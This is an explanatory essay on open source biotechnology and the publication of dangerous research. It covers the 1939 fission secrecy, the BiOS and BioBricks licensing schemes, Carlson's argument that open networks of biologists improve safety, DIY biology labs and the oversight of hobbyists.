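# Open Source Biotechnology and the Publication of Research on Dangerous Technologies

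## What does it mean to develop a dangerous technology in the open?

Open source biotechnology is a set of efforts to share biological parts, tools, materials and methods on terms borrowed from open source software. It developed from about 2000, and some of its founders argued that openness would make biology safer as well as making research cheaper. Researchers in nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) made the same claim about safety in their own fields. Others replied that some results should never be published.

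The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "open" can refer to half a dozen different things and "dangerous" to several more.

### Open source

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and edit. Computers usually run a compiled version that people can barely read, so a company that sells only the compiled version keeps its users from seeing how the program works. Open source software comes with its source code and a public licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the program.

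A program is open source only if its licence lets people do more than read the code. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the term, lists ten conditions in *The Open Source Definition* (2006). The licence must let people modify the program and distribute their modified versions, and it may not demand a royalty when someone sells a copy as part of a larger package. It also may not exclude any person, group or field of work (genetic research is one of the definition's own examples). This last condition matters for dangerous technologies because it rules out licences that forbid weapons work or admit only vetted users.

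A successful open-source program usually has a community of people, many of them unpaid, who report faults, fix them and add features. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives some of their reasons in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017): they enjoy the work, learn from it, need the program themselves, and can use good public code to show employers their skills. Firms also take part, for instance by giving software away and selling support for it.

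### What can be open or closed

Bostrom treats openness as having several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree, so a project can be more open in some than in others. Suppose, for example, that a community laboratory breeds a baker's yeast that makes dough rise well in a cold kitchen.

| What can be open or closed | In the yeast project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the result | The group tells a newspaper that it has such a yeast | Open |
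| Finding | A paper reports how fast the dough rises at each temperature | Open |
| Method | The breeding procedure stays in the laboratory's notebooks | Closed |
| Data | Measurements from every trial loaf sit in a public archive | Open |
| Code | The program that logs the measurements has an open source licence | Open |
| Physical material | Bakeries receive live yeast if they sign an agreement | Partly open |
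| Safety techniques | The group publishes its checks for contamination | Open |
| Aims | The group keeps quiet about its plan to sell the strain to a supermarket | Closed |

There is no good answer to whether this project is open, and the rows also depend on one another. A bakery with live yeast can grow as much as it likes without learning how the group bred it, so keeping the method secret protects less than it seems to. Open-weights AI models are closely similar. Training produces weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and a developer who releases them lets anyone run and modify the model even if the training code and data are never published.

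A person may also have the full written method and still fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put on paper. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) made a similar point about software in *Clopen AI*, arguing that sharing papers and data is less dangerous than sharing code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. That argument weakens as rebuilding becomes easier than it was in 2016. She also suggested publishing the code that specifies an AI system's objective while withholding the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could see what the developers were aiming at without getting the means to do it themselves.

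Researchers can choose when to release their work and who receives it, as well as what to release. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) separates these choices. The yeast group could publish its method after a year, or send it only to three other laboratories.

### Why scientists publish

Most scientists publish out of custom, without weighing all this up each time they finish an experiment. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Bostrom cites, described sharing results as a norm of science and called it "communist".

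Researchers publish out of self-interest as well as principle. Credit for a discovery generally goes to whoever publishes first, and that credit helps them get jobs and grants. Bostrom observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, so even a company with no interest in the common good has a reason to allow it. Publication also lets other people find mistakes by repeating an experiment, or build on the result without redoing the work.

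Publication can't be undone, because once thousands of people have copies of a paper, no author or government can collect them. A journal can retract a paper to warn readers not to trust it, but they can still read it. The problem is worse with software, because a copy of the program works as well as the original. Scientists who wrongly publish a result therefore can't correct the mistake, whereas those who wrongly withhold one can publish it later, though the delay may do harm, such as making a treatment available two years late.

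### Accident, misuse and concentrated power

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a disease spreads helps people who are trying to stop it, but could also help someone who wanted to spread it. Writers on the subject call the risk that someone will use true information to cause harm an information hazard.

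Misuse of this kind is the danger that openness most clearly increases, because a public result reaches hostile readers along with everyone else. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that the size of the increase depends on whether malicious people are paying attention, what skills and equipment they would need, and whether they would gain enough to justify the effort. Delaying release can help if defenders use the time.

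Accidents are different, since nobody intends them and more scrutiny might prevent some, though openness could also make them more likely. Bostrom argues that developers deceive themselves more easily about how safe their technology is than about how powerful it is, because its power gets tested all the time and its safety often doesn't. If he is right, outsiders have more to add on safety than on performance. But he also thinks that sharing code and ideas narrows the gap between competitors. A leading AI developer that needed six more months for safety work might then have to choose between skipping the work and losing its lead.

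A third danger, which secrecy increases, is that one company or state ends up with sole control of a powerful technology. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that reduced openness could leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Openness is only a partial remedy because, as Bostrom notes, if everybody has the same algorithms, the advantage passes to whoever has the most computing power and data.

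Two people can agree on every fact about a proposed release and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one is worried about terrorists and the other about monopolies.

### The many-eyes argument

The best-known argument that openness brings safety comes from software. In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond popularised the idea that if enough people look at a program's code, every bug will be easy for someone to fix.

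The argument for open source software starts from the fact that large programs contain faults their programmers missed. Only a company's own staff can search the code of a closed program, and colleagues tend to share blind spots. Users can complain about a failure but can't see its cause. When the code is open, a user can find the fault, correct it and send the correction back, and the licence lets everyone else use the corrected version. More users also means more varied use, so someone runs into each fault sooner. Supporters extend the argument to deliberate attacks, since security holes are faults too. They say attackers will find holes in closed programs anyway, so hiding the code mainly hinders the people who would fix them.

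All this assumes that enough competent people look for flaws, and that their fixes reach users before an attacker exploits the flaws. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for a virus or a machine than for software.

### The physicists who withheld their results

Scientists had to choose whether to publish or withhold research long before anyone spoke of open source. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the most famous case from letters, telegrams and interviews.

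In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow and perhaps make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists to keep such work from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being careful, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

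By the end of March Szilard and his friends had a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The Columbia group agreed to hold its papers, another group in Washington promised to co-operate, and two prominent British physicists offered support.

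Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold publication. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep the pact. They feared that those who broke it would get the credit, and that they would then lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany eventually. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries.

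The second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design. Fermi had a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor). He lost his temper at the suggestion that he hide it, but gave way when a senior colleague asked him to. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that pointed towards plutonium. Then in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had missed the connection with fission, published the first step of Turner's route. Protests from other scientists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already proposing a voluntary scheme to journal editors. A committee of physicists would read papers on fission before publication and hold the sensitive ones, which would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks the scheme covered all American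 fission research, without any government involvement.

The secrecy held. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because it lacked new work that wasn't secret. The chemists and physicists who discovered plutonium submitted their letters in early 1941, but the letters weren't published until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They were among 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor had listed for release. The discoverers still received credit, and two of them shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

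Whether the secrecy changed the war is much less clear. Weart thought it conceivable that it did, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's figure might have corrected them. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, trace the German decision mainly to materials. American manufacturers made graphite, the form of carbon that reactors use, from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke that German manufacturers didn't have. In 1941 a German physicist found that boron was contaminating their graphite, and in its February 1942 review the army acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. If that account is right, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's figure that they didn't soon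 find out, and it would not have given them better graphite. The case for withholding Turner's paper can't be tested, but it looks stronger because the paper described a route to a bomb that others might have missed.

Censors hid the findings and methods of fission research, but the absence of papers showed that there was something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British, American and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

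They also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, one editor saw nearly every important American physics paper, and by June 1940 the German army was overrunning France. Biologists who work at home and programmers who post code online have no such editor, and a good deal of what they share is harmless or plainly useful. The question therefore has to be for which technologies, and for which parts of the work, openness reduces danger, rather than whether openness is safe in general.

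## How did open source biotechnology arise, and what does it share?

In October 2000, Carlson and Brent, two researchers at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, California, asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, for money to start an "Open Source Biology" (*DARPA Open-Source Biology Letter*, 2000). They pointed out that plenty of genetic data was already free, but the parts and know-how for building new organisms were not. They wrote that in plant biology, four corporations held enough materials and patents to make most of the genetically modified plants anyone might want. They proposed a public stock of well-understood components that would work together, like the core of a computer's operating system. Individuals and small groups would maintain the components they cared about and get credit for them.

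The following year, in a more ambitious essay, *Biological Technology in 2050*, Rob Carlson (2001) predicted that biological engineering would go from a profession to a trade to a hobby, as DNA machines became cheap enough for small businesses and eventually for people working in their garages. Poorer countries could grow products in vats and skip the first world's heavy industry, much as parts of Africa were skipping telephone lines. He called the dangers "real and considerable" but thought research and education were a better response than restriction.

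### Parts, students and amateurs

The first large collection of shared parts, the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003. Tom Knight and Randy Rettberg, who had helped build the early internet before moving into biology in mid-career, created it with a younger engineer, Drew Endy. They wanted biologists to have a catalogue like those electronics engineers use, with components that fit together and behave as described.

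Students filled the Registry through the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM). Five universities sent teams to the first intercollegiate competition in 2004. Each team gets a kit of parts from the Registry, spends a summer building something with them, and must add its own new parts to the collection. One early team made a layer of bacteria that could take a photograph. By 2017 the Registry had more than 20,000 entries, according to *Before Peer Production* (Grewal, 2017), the fullest legal history of the movement. Grewal sits on the board of one of the movement's main organisations. *Opening options for material transfer* (Kahl, Molloy and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of students taking part in iGEM at about 6,000 a year.

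Two other institutions came from the same group of people. Members of Endy's and Knight's laboratories started OpenWetWare in 2005, a wiki where research groups post their protocols and notes. The BioBricks Foundation, a non-profit set up to keep standard parts free for anyone to use, followed in 2006 and soon sought legal help.

Amateurs organised a little later. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell, who had worked for iGEM, founded DIYbio.org in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2008 as a website and mailing list for people who wanted to do biology outside universities and companies. The list had about 2,000 members by 2010, though many only read it. Enthusiasts then began to rent rooms and share equipment. Genspace opened a community laboratory in Brooklyn in December 2010, and BioCurious, which had raised about $35,000 on Kickstarter, opened one in California the next year.

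### CAMBIA and the blue plants

Richard Jefferson, a molecular biologist, tried giving his work away in the 1980s and did not like the result. He had developed a tool called GUS, a gene that turns plant tissue blue wherever it is active, so that researchers can see whether they have transferred a gene successfully. In *Science as Social Enterprise*, Jefferson recalls posting hundreds of kits to laboratories around the world with no licence, only a letter saying he had applied for a patent but wanted everybody to use the tool. Scientists working for Monsanto used it to make the company's herbicide-resistant soybeans, which Jefferson describes as the biggest money-maker in the history of plant biotechnology.

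Jefferson had no objection to Monsanto using GUS. "I just wanted 300 other companies to compete with them," he told a panel in Geneva, according to Saez (2018), in *Licensing Experts Share Experiences At WIPO*. To compete, those companies also needed a way to get genes into plants. The usual way was to use *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that inserts some of its own DNA into plants. Publicly funded laboratories had discovered this. Jefferson counts more than a thousand patents on it over the next 20 years, with the important ones ending up with a few multinationals.

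So CAMBIA, the non-profit institute he had founded in Canberra in the early 1990s, developed a different method of gene transfer and looked for a way to share it and keep it shared. On 10 February 2005 it launched a licensing scheme called BiOS and an online workshop called BioForge, where scientists were supposed to improve the tools together.

Jefferson willingly borrowed the term "open source" from software. He spells BiOS out as "Biological Open Source", and a biography on the site of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, calls it "the biological open source movement". The terms of its licence led other people to doubt whether the scheme was open source.

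### What they wanted from openness

The founders had several motives, and these called for different kinds of sharing.

Jefferson was mainly concerned with access for poorer countries. As a young researcher in Cambridge, England, he had worked beside scientists from India, Pakistan, Africa and Latin America, and some of them told him they would probably never be able to use the new techniques at home. People in that position need cheap tools and permission to sell the seeds they produce with those tools.

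The MIT engineers worried more about patents blocking the field. Rettberg told Grewal that in his computing days he had watched lawyers from rival firms measure the height of the stacks of patents they were about to swap. These swaps let the big firms keep working but shut out newcomers who had no patents to trade. Biology already had its own examples of blocking patents, including one held by the US government that was so broad it seemed to cover any use of genes to carry out the basic functions of computing.

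Students and hobbyists mostly wanted to learn, and they hardly needed a licence for that, because patent owners rarely sue universities over research. Problems arise when a student wants to turn a summer project into a company. Kahl and colleagues describe iGEM participants who could not use materials they had developed themselves because the terms on which laboratories exchange samples ruled out commercial use.

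Another reason was that laboratory equipment was expensive. Amateurs designed cheaper versions of standard equipment and published the plans. OpenPCR, a machine for copying DNA, went on sale in 2011 as a kit for around $600, when commercial machines cost thousands. Equipment design is the part of the movement closest to open source software, since circuit diagrams and control programs raise none of the legal problems that DNA does.

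Carlson and Brent had one more motive, safety, and for that they carried the many-eyes argument over to engineered organisms.

### Why a software licence doesn't work on DNA

A programmer owns the copyright in a program from the moment she writes it, without having to apply or pay. Nobody else may copy or adapt the program without her permission, so she can attach conditions to that permission. The best-known open source licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes an improved version to let others use, change and share it on the same terms, a condition programmers call copyleft. It binds people the author has never met, because anyone who ignores it has no permission and is breaking the law.

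The BioBricks Foundation at first hoped to do the same for biology. A DNA sequence is much like code, and several legal scholars have argued that copyright should cover it, but the idea has had little uptake outside law journals. Grewal explains that the foundation gave up on it because copyright protects a particular way of expressing something, not its function. If only one sequence can do a job, copyright shouldn't cover it, and if several can, a user who dislikes the conditions can switch to another. Courts could extend copyright to functions, but companies could then also use it to restrict access to genes for most of a century, far longer than a patent lasts.

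That left patents. Engineered DNA can generally qualify for one. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a natural gene just by isolating it, but allowed patents on complementary DNA, an edited version that scientists make in the laboratory. An inventor has to apply, however, and define exactly what the patent covers, and pay for the lawyers. At Grewal's figure of $25,000 per patent, protecting a collection of 10,000 parts in the United States alone would cost

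10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million.

When someone mentioned this sum to Endy, he replied that if the foundation ever had that much money, it should spend it on making new parts.

A cheaper plan was to patent a few techniques that everybody needed and use those patents as leverage. The board thought this would set a bad example for companies, and it might also have slowed commercial work. Requiring users to share their improvements would have put off investors, who usually expect patents in return for paying the high start-up costs of biotechnology.

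A maker with neither copyright nor a patent on a part can still use a contract, but it binds only the people who agree to it. If one of them passes the part to someone else, the contract does not bind that person.

DNA also differs from code in that people often send it through the post. The owner of a sample can set terms for handing it over, and universities do this through material transfer agreements. *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) describes these as enforceable contracts on how others may obtain and use a laboratory's materials. The most common standard version, from 1995, forbids recipients to pass the material on or use it commercially. Kahl and colleagues argue that these restrictions make little sense for most everyday research materials, which are worth little individually and whose owners will probably never check whether recipients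 comply. The restrictions also favour large companies, which can have the DNA made from scratch using the published sequence, while a small company may not be able to afford to.

### One part, three agreements

Suppose someone makes a DNA part that turns leaves blue when the plant needs water. A seed company obtains the part and improves it. A farmers' cooperative would like to use it too.

Under BiOS, the maker would be CAMBIA, which would hold a patent on the part. The seed company signs a licence that lets it use the part in agriculture worldwide, without royalties, and sell the products it develops. For the physical materials, it signs a second agreement and pays an annual fee for at least three years, at a rate that depends on its type of organisation and number of employees. If the company improves the part, it has to license the improvement back to CAMBIA, which passes it on to every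 other licensee. Because the seed company has only a narrow right to sublicense, the cooperative has to sign with CAMBIA itself, and it then receives the improvement along with the original.

Janet Hope, a lawyer at the Australian National University, reviewed these terms clause by clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list and asked whether they qualified as open source. *Biological Open Source* (Rosen, 2006), a reply by the software lawyer Lawrence Rosen, quotes her whole message. The restriction to agriculture appeared to break the rule against excluding fields of work. Hope objected more to the fees and reporting duties, which she considered a significant departure from open source principles if access to materials is the biological equivalent of access to source code. She also wondered why improvements had to go through CAMBIA when the licence could have told users to release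 them on the same terms. She did see a case for the restriction to one field, because an owner who has sold the exclusive rights for cotton can still share the technique for everything else, and a strict ban on such limits would keep that technique out of the commons altogether.

Rosen asked what was so unusual about biology that it needed a new kind of licence. He pointed out that Microsoft, Sun and IBM had already promised not to enforce certain patents, and that people generally accepted those promises as compatible with open source. The BioBricks Foundation eventually settled on a similar promise.

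The result was the BioBrick Public Agreement, which appeared around 2010. The maker of the blue-leaf part needs no patent. She signs a contributor agreement online and discloses the part publicly with a digital time stamp, which should stop anyone else from patenting it as a new invention. She also promises never to enforce any patent she has, or later gets, on the part against people who have signed the matching user agreement. The seed company signs that agreement once and can then use every part in the collection. It may sell what it makes and patent its improvement. The cooperative can also sign and use the original part, but the company can refuse to share the improved version with it.

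Users also promise to avoid intentionally harmful, negligent or unsafe uses. Software licences that meet the Open Source Definition can't restrict use in this way, so the biologists deliberately made their agreement less open. Grewal, who helped draft it, is unsure whether a court would enforce the clause, and by 2017 the foundation was considering dropping it.

The BioBrick agreement mainly covers sequences as information, as *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials* explains, so it is most useful to people who can have DNA made. For physical samples, the foundation and OpenPlant, a British research centre, produced the Open Material Transfer Agreement (OpenMTA), which they presented in 2018 after three years of work. Under it, the maker's university sends the seed company a tube of the DNA. The company may use the DNA for any lawful purpose, including sale, as long as it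 credits the maker and reports back if the university wants it to. It may also pass the original or an improved version to the cooperative, on the same terms or stricter ones. Kahl and colleagues deliberately left out a copyleft condition so that institutions could accept the material without restricting what they could do with anything they later made from it. The recipient still has to check whether somebody else's patent covers the part.

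So the cooperative is sure of getting the improvement only under BiOS. Under the other two agreements it depends on the seed company's goodwill, and a large company could do with the part roughly what Monsanto did with GUS. The BioBricks board knew this and was counting on habits of sharing, which it hoped iGEM would teach, to keep improvements shared as copyleft does in software.

Some plant breeders still use copyleft. The OpenSourceSeeds licence requires every future grower to pass on the same rights to users of any improved variety. Copyleft suits seeds better than DNA parts because seeds usually change hands physically, so the terms can go with the packet. Even so, the Open Source Seed Initiative in the United States met so many legal obstacles that it began to rely more on persuasion than on an enforceable licence.

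### What came of it

BioForge closed in 2008, three years after it opened. It had attracted some 2,500 registered users, according to a timeline on WIPO's website, and more than 200 organisations had taken out licences. Yet Jefferson told the Geneva panel that no public institution had complied with the terms and that the shared tools had not noticeably improved. He blamed incentives, saying that public researchers infringe useful patents every day because they face no consequences.

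If Jefferson is right, a patent-based commons has a problem that software never had. A university laboratory that can already use a technique without being sued gains little by signing a licence that obliges it to report and share its improvements. But Jefferson was explaining the failure of his own project, and the fees and paperwork that Hope described can't have helped. The failure of BiOS shows that scientists wouldn't accept its terms, and a version with lower fees and less paperwork might have done better.

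iGEM has lasted much longer. It became an independent foundation in 2012 and has held its final in Paris since 2022, with several hundred teams now entering each year. Its success as a school is easier to demonstrate than its success as a source of parts. In a 2008 survey of participants that Grewal cites, 45% said that poor-quality parts had seriously held back their work. Students have one summer to finish a project and then most of them move on, so a part that barely worked in September may have nobody looking after it by Christmas. Carlson and Brent had imagined people who would maintain their components for years. The Registry got thousands of contributors and rather few maintainers.

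The most celebrated product of synthetic biology in those years, yeast that makes the malaria drug artemisinin, owed little to open licences. Its developers relied on ordinary patents, an industrial partner and charitable funding. By 2018 the non-profit repository Addgene, the busiest supplier of shared DNA, had sent more than 950,000 samples to institutions in 93 countries, mostly on the restrictive 1995 terms. Biologists were evidently willing to share on a large scale without the movement's agreements, at least with other academics.

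Part of the patent problem ended as patents expired. Green fluorescent protein, which researchers use to make cells glow, was once often cited as a tool covered by overlapping patent claims, and the BioBricks Foundation offered free alternatives to it. Kahl and colleagues list the patents that one company had gathered on the protein, all of which had expired by the end of 2017. Patents last about 20 years, so the basic tools of the 1990s are now free whatever licence their inventors chose, but patents on newer tools are still a problem.

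The OpenMTA's first signatories included universities, companies and community laboratories, but the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much they share, because they can still choose other terms for each transfer. CAMBIA no longer runs a workshop for shared tools and has put its effort into a free patent database, now called The Lens, which helps people find out who owns which patents. The community laboratories, such as Genspace, which still teaches classes in Brooklyn, have stayed small and local. They depend on fees, donations and volunteers, which limits what their members can attempt.

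The movement has therefore shared many sequences and samples, some equipment designs and a lot of teaching. It has been less successful at sharing reliability and skill. On the same Geneva panel as Jefferson, a patent lawyer from the drug company Bayer said the hard part of licensing has less to do with patents than with tacit knowledge, which "exists in people's brains".

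## Do open communities of biologists make biology safer?

Even if open source biotechnology shared less than its founders hoped, it might make people safer by letting them see what others are working on. Carlson made the fullest case for this in *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (*Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, 2003). After someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators in 2001, some politicians and scientists wanted to limit who could do biology and what they could publish, but Carlson thought such limits would probably backfire.

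### Carlson's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The tools of molecular biology are getting cheaper and easier to use, so they will spread to amateurs and to every country.
2. Governments can't prevent this by controlling materials. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium in a form that takes a large plant to produce, whereas living things are everywhere and copy themselves.
3. If governments ban the tools or the knowledge anyway, people will get them on a black market that nobody can observe.
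4. People in an open network ask each other for advice and show off their results, so other members know who is doing what.
5. When something dangerous does appear, the network contains many people who know enough to help.

To support the first step, he plotted how much DNA one person could read or write in a day, and found that both were growing about as fast as the power of computer chips, or faster. He also pointed to the used laboratory equipment on eBay. His example of a black market was clandestine drug laboratories, which have outlasted decades of police work. He also cited the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments did not grasp its size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Intelligence agencies that had misjudged such a large programme were unlikely to find a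 laboratory in a garage.

Carlson recommended that governments encourage open networks of researchers at every level, develop sensors to detect biological threats in the environment, and speed up work on technology for responding to them.

The drug comparison is only partly apt. Illegal drug laboratories survive because huge numbers of customers pay for their products, but hardly anyone wants to buy a pathogen. A ban on ordinary laboratory equipment might well create a black market, since plenty of harmless people want the equipment, but that is an argument against broad bans, not narrow ones. The Soviet example shows that governments can miss a secret programme, but an open network of hobbyists would have missed it too.

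### How the forecasts turned out

Carlson was right that the tools would spread. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and around $1,000 by the mid-2010s, though the price of writing DNA fell much more slowly. In 2005, Carlson built a laboratory in his garage with equipment he bought online. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013), in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, counted at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the movement's own directory lists 64 worldwide.

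Skill spread more slowly than equipment. In a 2010 talk, Carlson said that professionals have trouble building anything dangerous and mostly fail even with $10 million to spend. He expected this to get easier, but not for a long time.

In the same talk he complained that a new vaccine still took six months to a year at best, although the technology existed to make one in a week, and that people would be helpless against a second SARS. Ten years later, in January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and researchers designed vaccines against it within days. But trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December.

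Amateurs did volunteer to help, as Carlson had predicted. Eireiner (2025) reports in *Envisioning grassroots science* that the OPENCOVID19 project attracted more than 4,000 people who wanted to develop cheap, open tools against COVID-19. But they could do little to help with the slowest work, because volunteers can't run a vaccine trial on 40,000 people or build a sterile factory.

The pandemic also showed the limits of detection. Health authorities everywhere knew about the virus by the end of January, and it still spread around the world. An open network would do far more good if it exposed a dangerous project before anything got out, but it could do that only if the dangerous person were visible to its members.

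### Who joins an open network

Carlson assumed that anyone trying something new needs advice and will have to ask for it. This is plausible for a beginner, but many members of the DIYbio mailing list only read it. They can find answers in the open archive without posting, so members learn only about those who contribute.

Working beside other people doesn't guarantee that they will detect an attacker either. In 2008 the US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. Ivins had worked for years among expert colleagues in a guarded building. If the department was right, they did not identify him as the culprit for most of the investigation.

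Two recent American cases involved laboratories that no open network knew about. In Reedley, a farming town in California, a code enforcement officer noticed a bad smell and a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), she found workers filling pregnancy test kits, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and refrigerators and vials with labels such as "Malaria" and "Ebola". A county court filing listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, but nobody tested the vials. Prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, over mislabelled medical devices and false statements, but not over running an illicit laboratory, which his lawyer denied. According to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), a court delayed his sentencing after his conviction,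 which left time for a motion for a new trial. State health officials were still removing material from the site in November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

On 31 January 2026 police searched a Las Vegas garage that they linked to the same man. A cleaner had alerted them after she and others who went inside fell ill, according to police reports quoted in Yated's *Secret Chinese Biolabs Inside U.S. Pose Growing Threat*. These are allegations, and nobody has shown what made her ill.

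*DIY biology a risk in the making* uses the Las Vegas garage as evidence that amateurs can now set up a working laboratory at home. That inference seems weak, because police connect the garage to a commercial operation, not to hobbyists. The cases are better evidence about how hidden laboratories are detected. A smell and a worried cleaner exposed these ones, and the openness of other biologists made no difference. The cases do, however, support Carlson's point that governments are bad at finding such laboratories.

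### Codes, advisers and locked doors

Hobbyists began writing their own rules in 2011. DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, brought together delegates from Europe in May and from the United States in July, and each group drafted a code of ethics. Both codes call for transparency, safe practices, open access, education and peaceful purposes. The Europeans added modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and accountability, and the Americans added tinkering. Neither draft includes a penalty for breaking it, and Grushkin and colleagues acknowledge that not every hobbyist signed up.

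In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center launched *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a free service that gave practical advice. Anyone could send in a question, and a panel made up mostly of university safety officers discussed it and posted the answer publicly. This applied the many-eyes idea to safety, and beginners who would never have met a safety officer could get a careful reply. The service depended entirely on volunteers and has since closed. In its farewell notice, the service advised people to look for a sympathetic professional at a local university.

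The community laboratories had firmer safety arrangements. Genspace recruited an outside advisory board in December 2011. According to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, the board answers safety questions, reviews some projects and checks that the laboratory follows the federal guidelines on engineered DNA. Genspace's directors assess each new member and project. In most community laboratories, directors also approve the materials people buy, bring in or take away. Most laboratories allow only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill.

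These measures probably prevent more harm than the codes do, but most of them restrict access. A laboratory that interviews applicants and turns some away is doing what an open source licence forbids. Members in Britain told Eireiner that their community laboratory could get materials that safety and security rules would normally stop them from ordering to a home address. Suppliers are in effect trusting the laboratory to check its members, and would have much less reason to trust one that let in anybody.

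The community laboratories are evidence that amateurs can govern themselves, at least when they share a room and someone controls access to it. We learn less from them about openness as Carlson meant it, where people around the world monitor each other online.

### The FBI comes to visit

American hobbyists had good reason to worry about the police. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, called emergency services after his wife died in her sleep. Officers saw his laboratory equipment, and federal agents in protective suits soon searched the house. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. Carlson said in 2010 that he had once feared a visit from armed officers in biohazard gear, but that such misunderstandings had become less likely.

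By then the FBI was trying to get to know the hobbyists. In 2011 and 2012 it invited leading hobbyists to multi-day conferences, where each side explained its work and its worries. Most directors of American community laboratories gained a contact at the bureau. Grushkin and colleagues say both sides benefited, because laboratory members knew whom to call about suspicious behaviour, and agents who had seen a community laboratory were less likely to overreact to a false alarm.

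The journalist Howard Wolinsky reported in *EMBO Reports* in 2016 that European biohackers remained sceptical of the FBI's intentions. Their doubts are a problem for Carlson's argument, which relies on people talking freely. Hobbyists who think a careless remark might reach the police will say less, so less can be learned from the network. In Britain, a regulator told Eireiner that the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees laboratory safety, gathers covert "intelligence" on DIY biology and has occasional informal contact with hobbyists. If hobbyists know about the covert work, they may say less in those informal conversations too.

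Outreach also misses people who don't belong to a laboratory. In July 2026, police, FBI agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old university graduate in Irvine, California. The teenager was doing independent cancer research, and the family's lawyer called the incident a misunderstanding over legal chemicals (Silva, 2026, *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*). It was the second visit of the year, after a February investigation that had involved the family's landlord (MyNewsLA, 2026, *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again*). A community laboratory might have prevented the visits by vouching for the work or advising against it.

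### What the surveys found

Around 2010, newspapers often wrote about biohackers working in closets. Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of the movement between January and March 2013 to find out what biohackers were doing. They advertised it on the DIYbio.org message board, in the online forums of community laboratories and hackerspaces (shared workshops, mostly for electronics), and through community leaders. They received 359 responses, some of them incomplete, from roughly one in ten of the 3,000 to 4,000 people they estimated were in the movement.

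| Question | Result in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Worked only at home | 8% (23 people) |
| Did some or all of their work in an academic, corporate or government laboratory | 28% |
| Had added a gene to bacteria in the past two years | about 45% |
| Had synthesised a gene in the past two years | 13% |
| Had worked with Biosafety Level 2 organisms in the past two years | 6% (12 of 210) |
| Favoured openness about their work | 73% |
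| Wanted more government oversight now | 25% |
| Wanted government oversight in the future | 43% |

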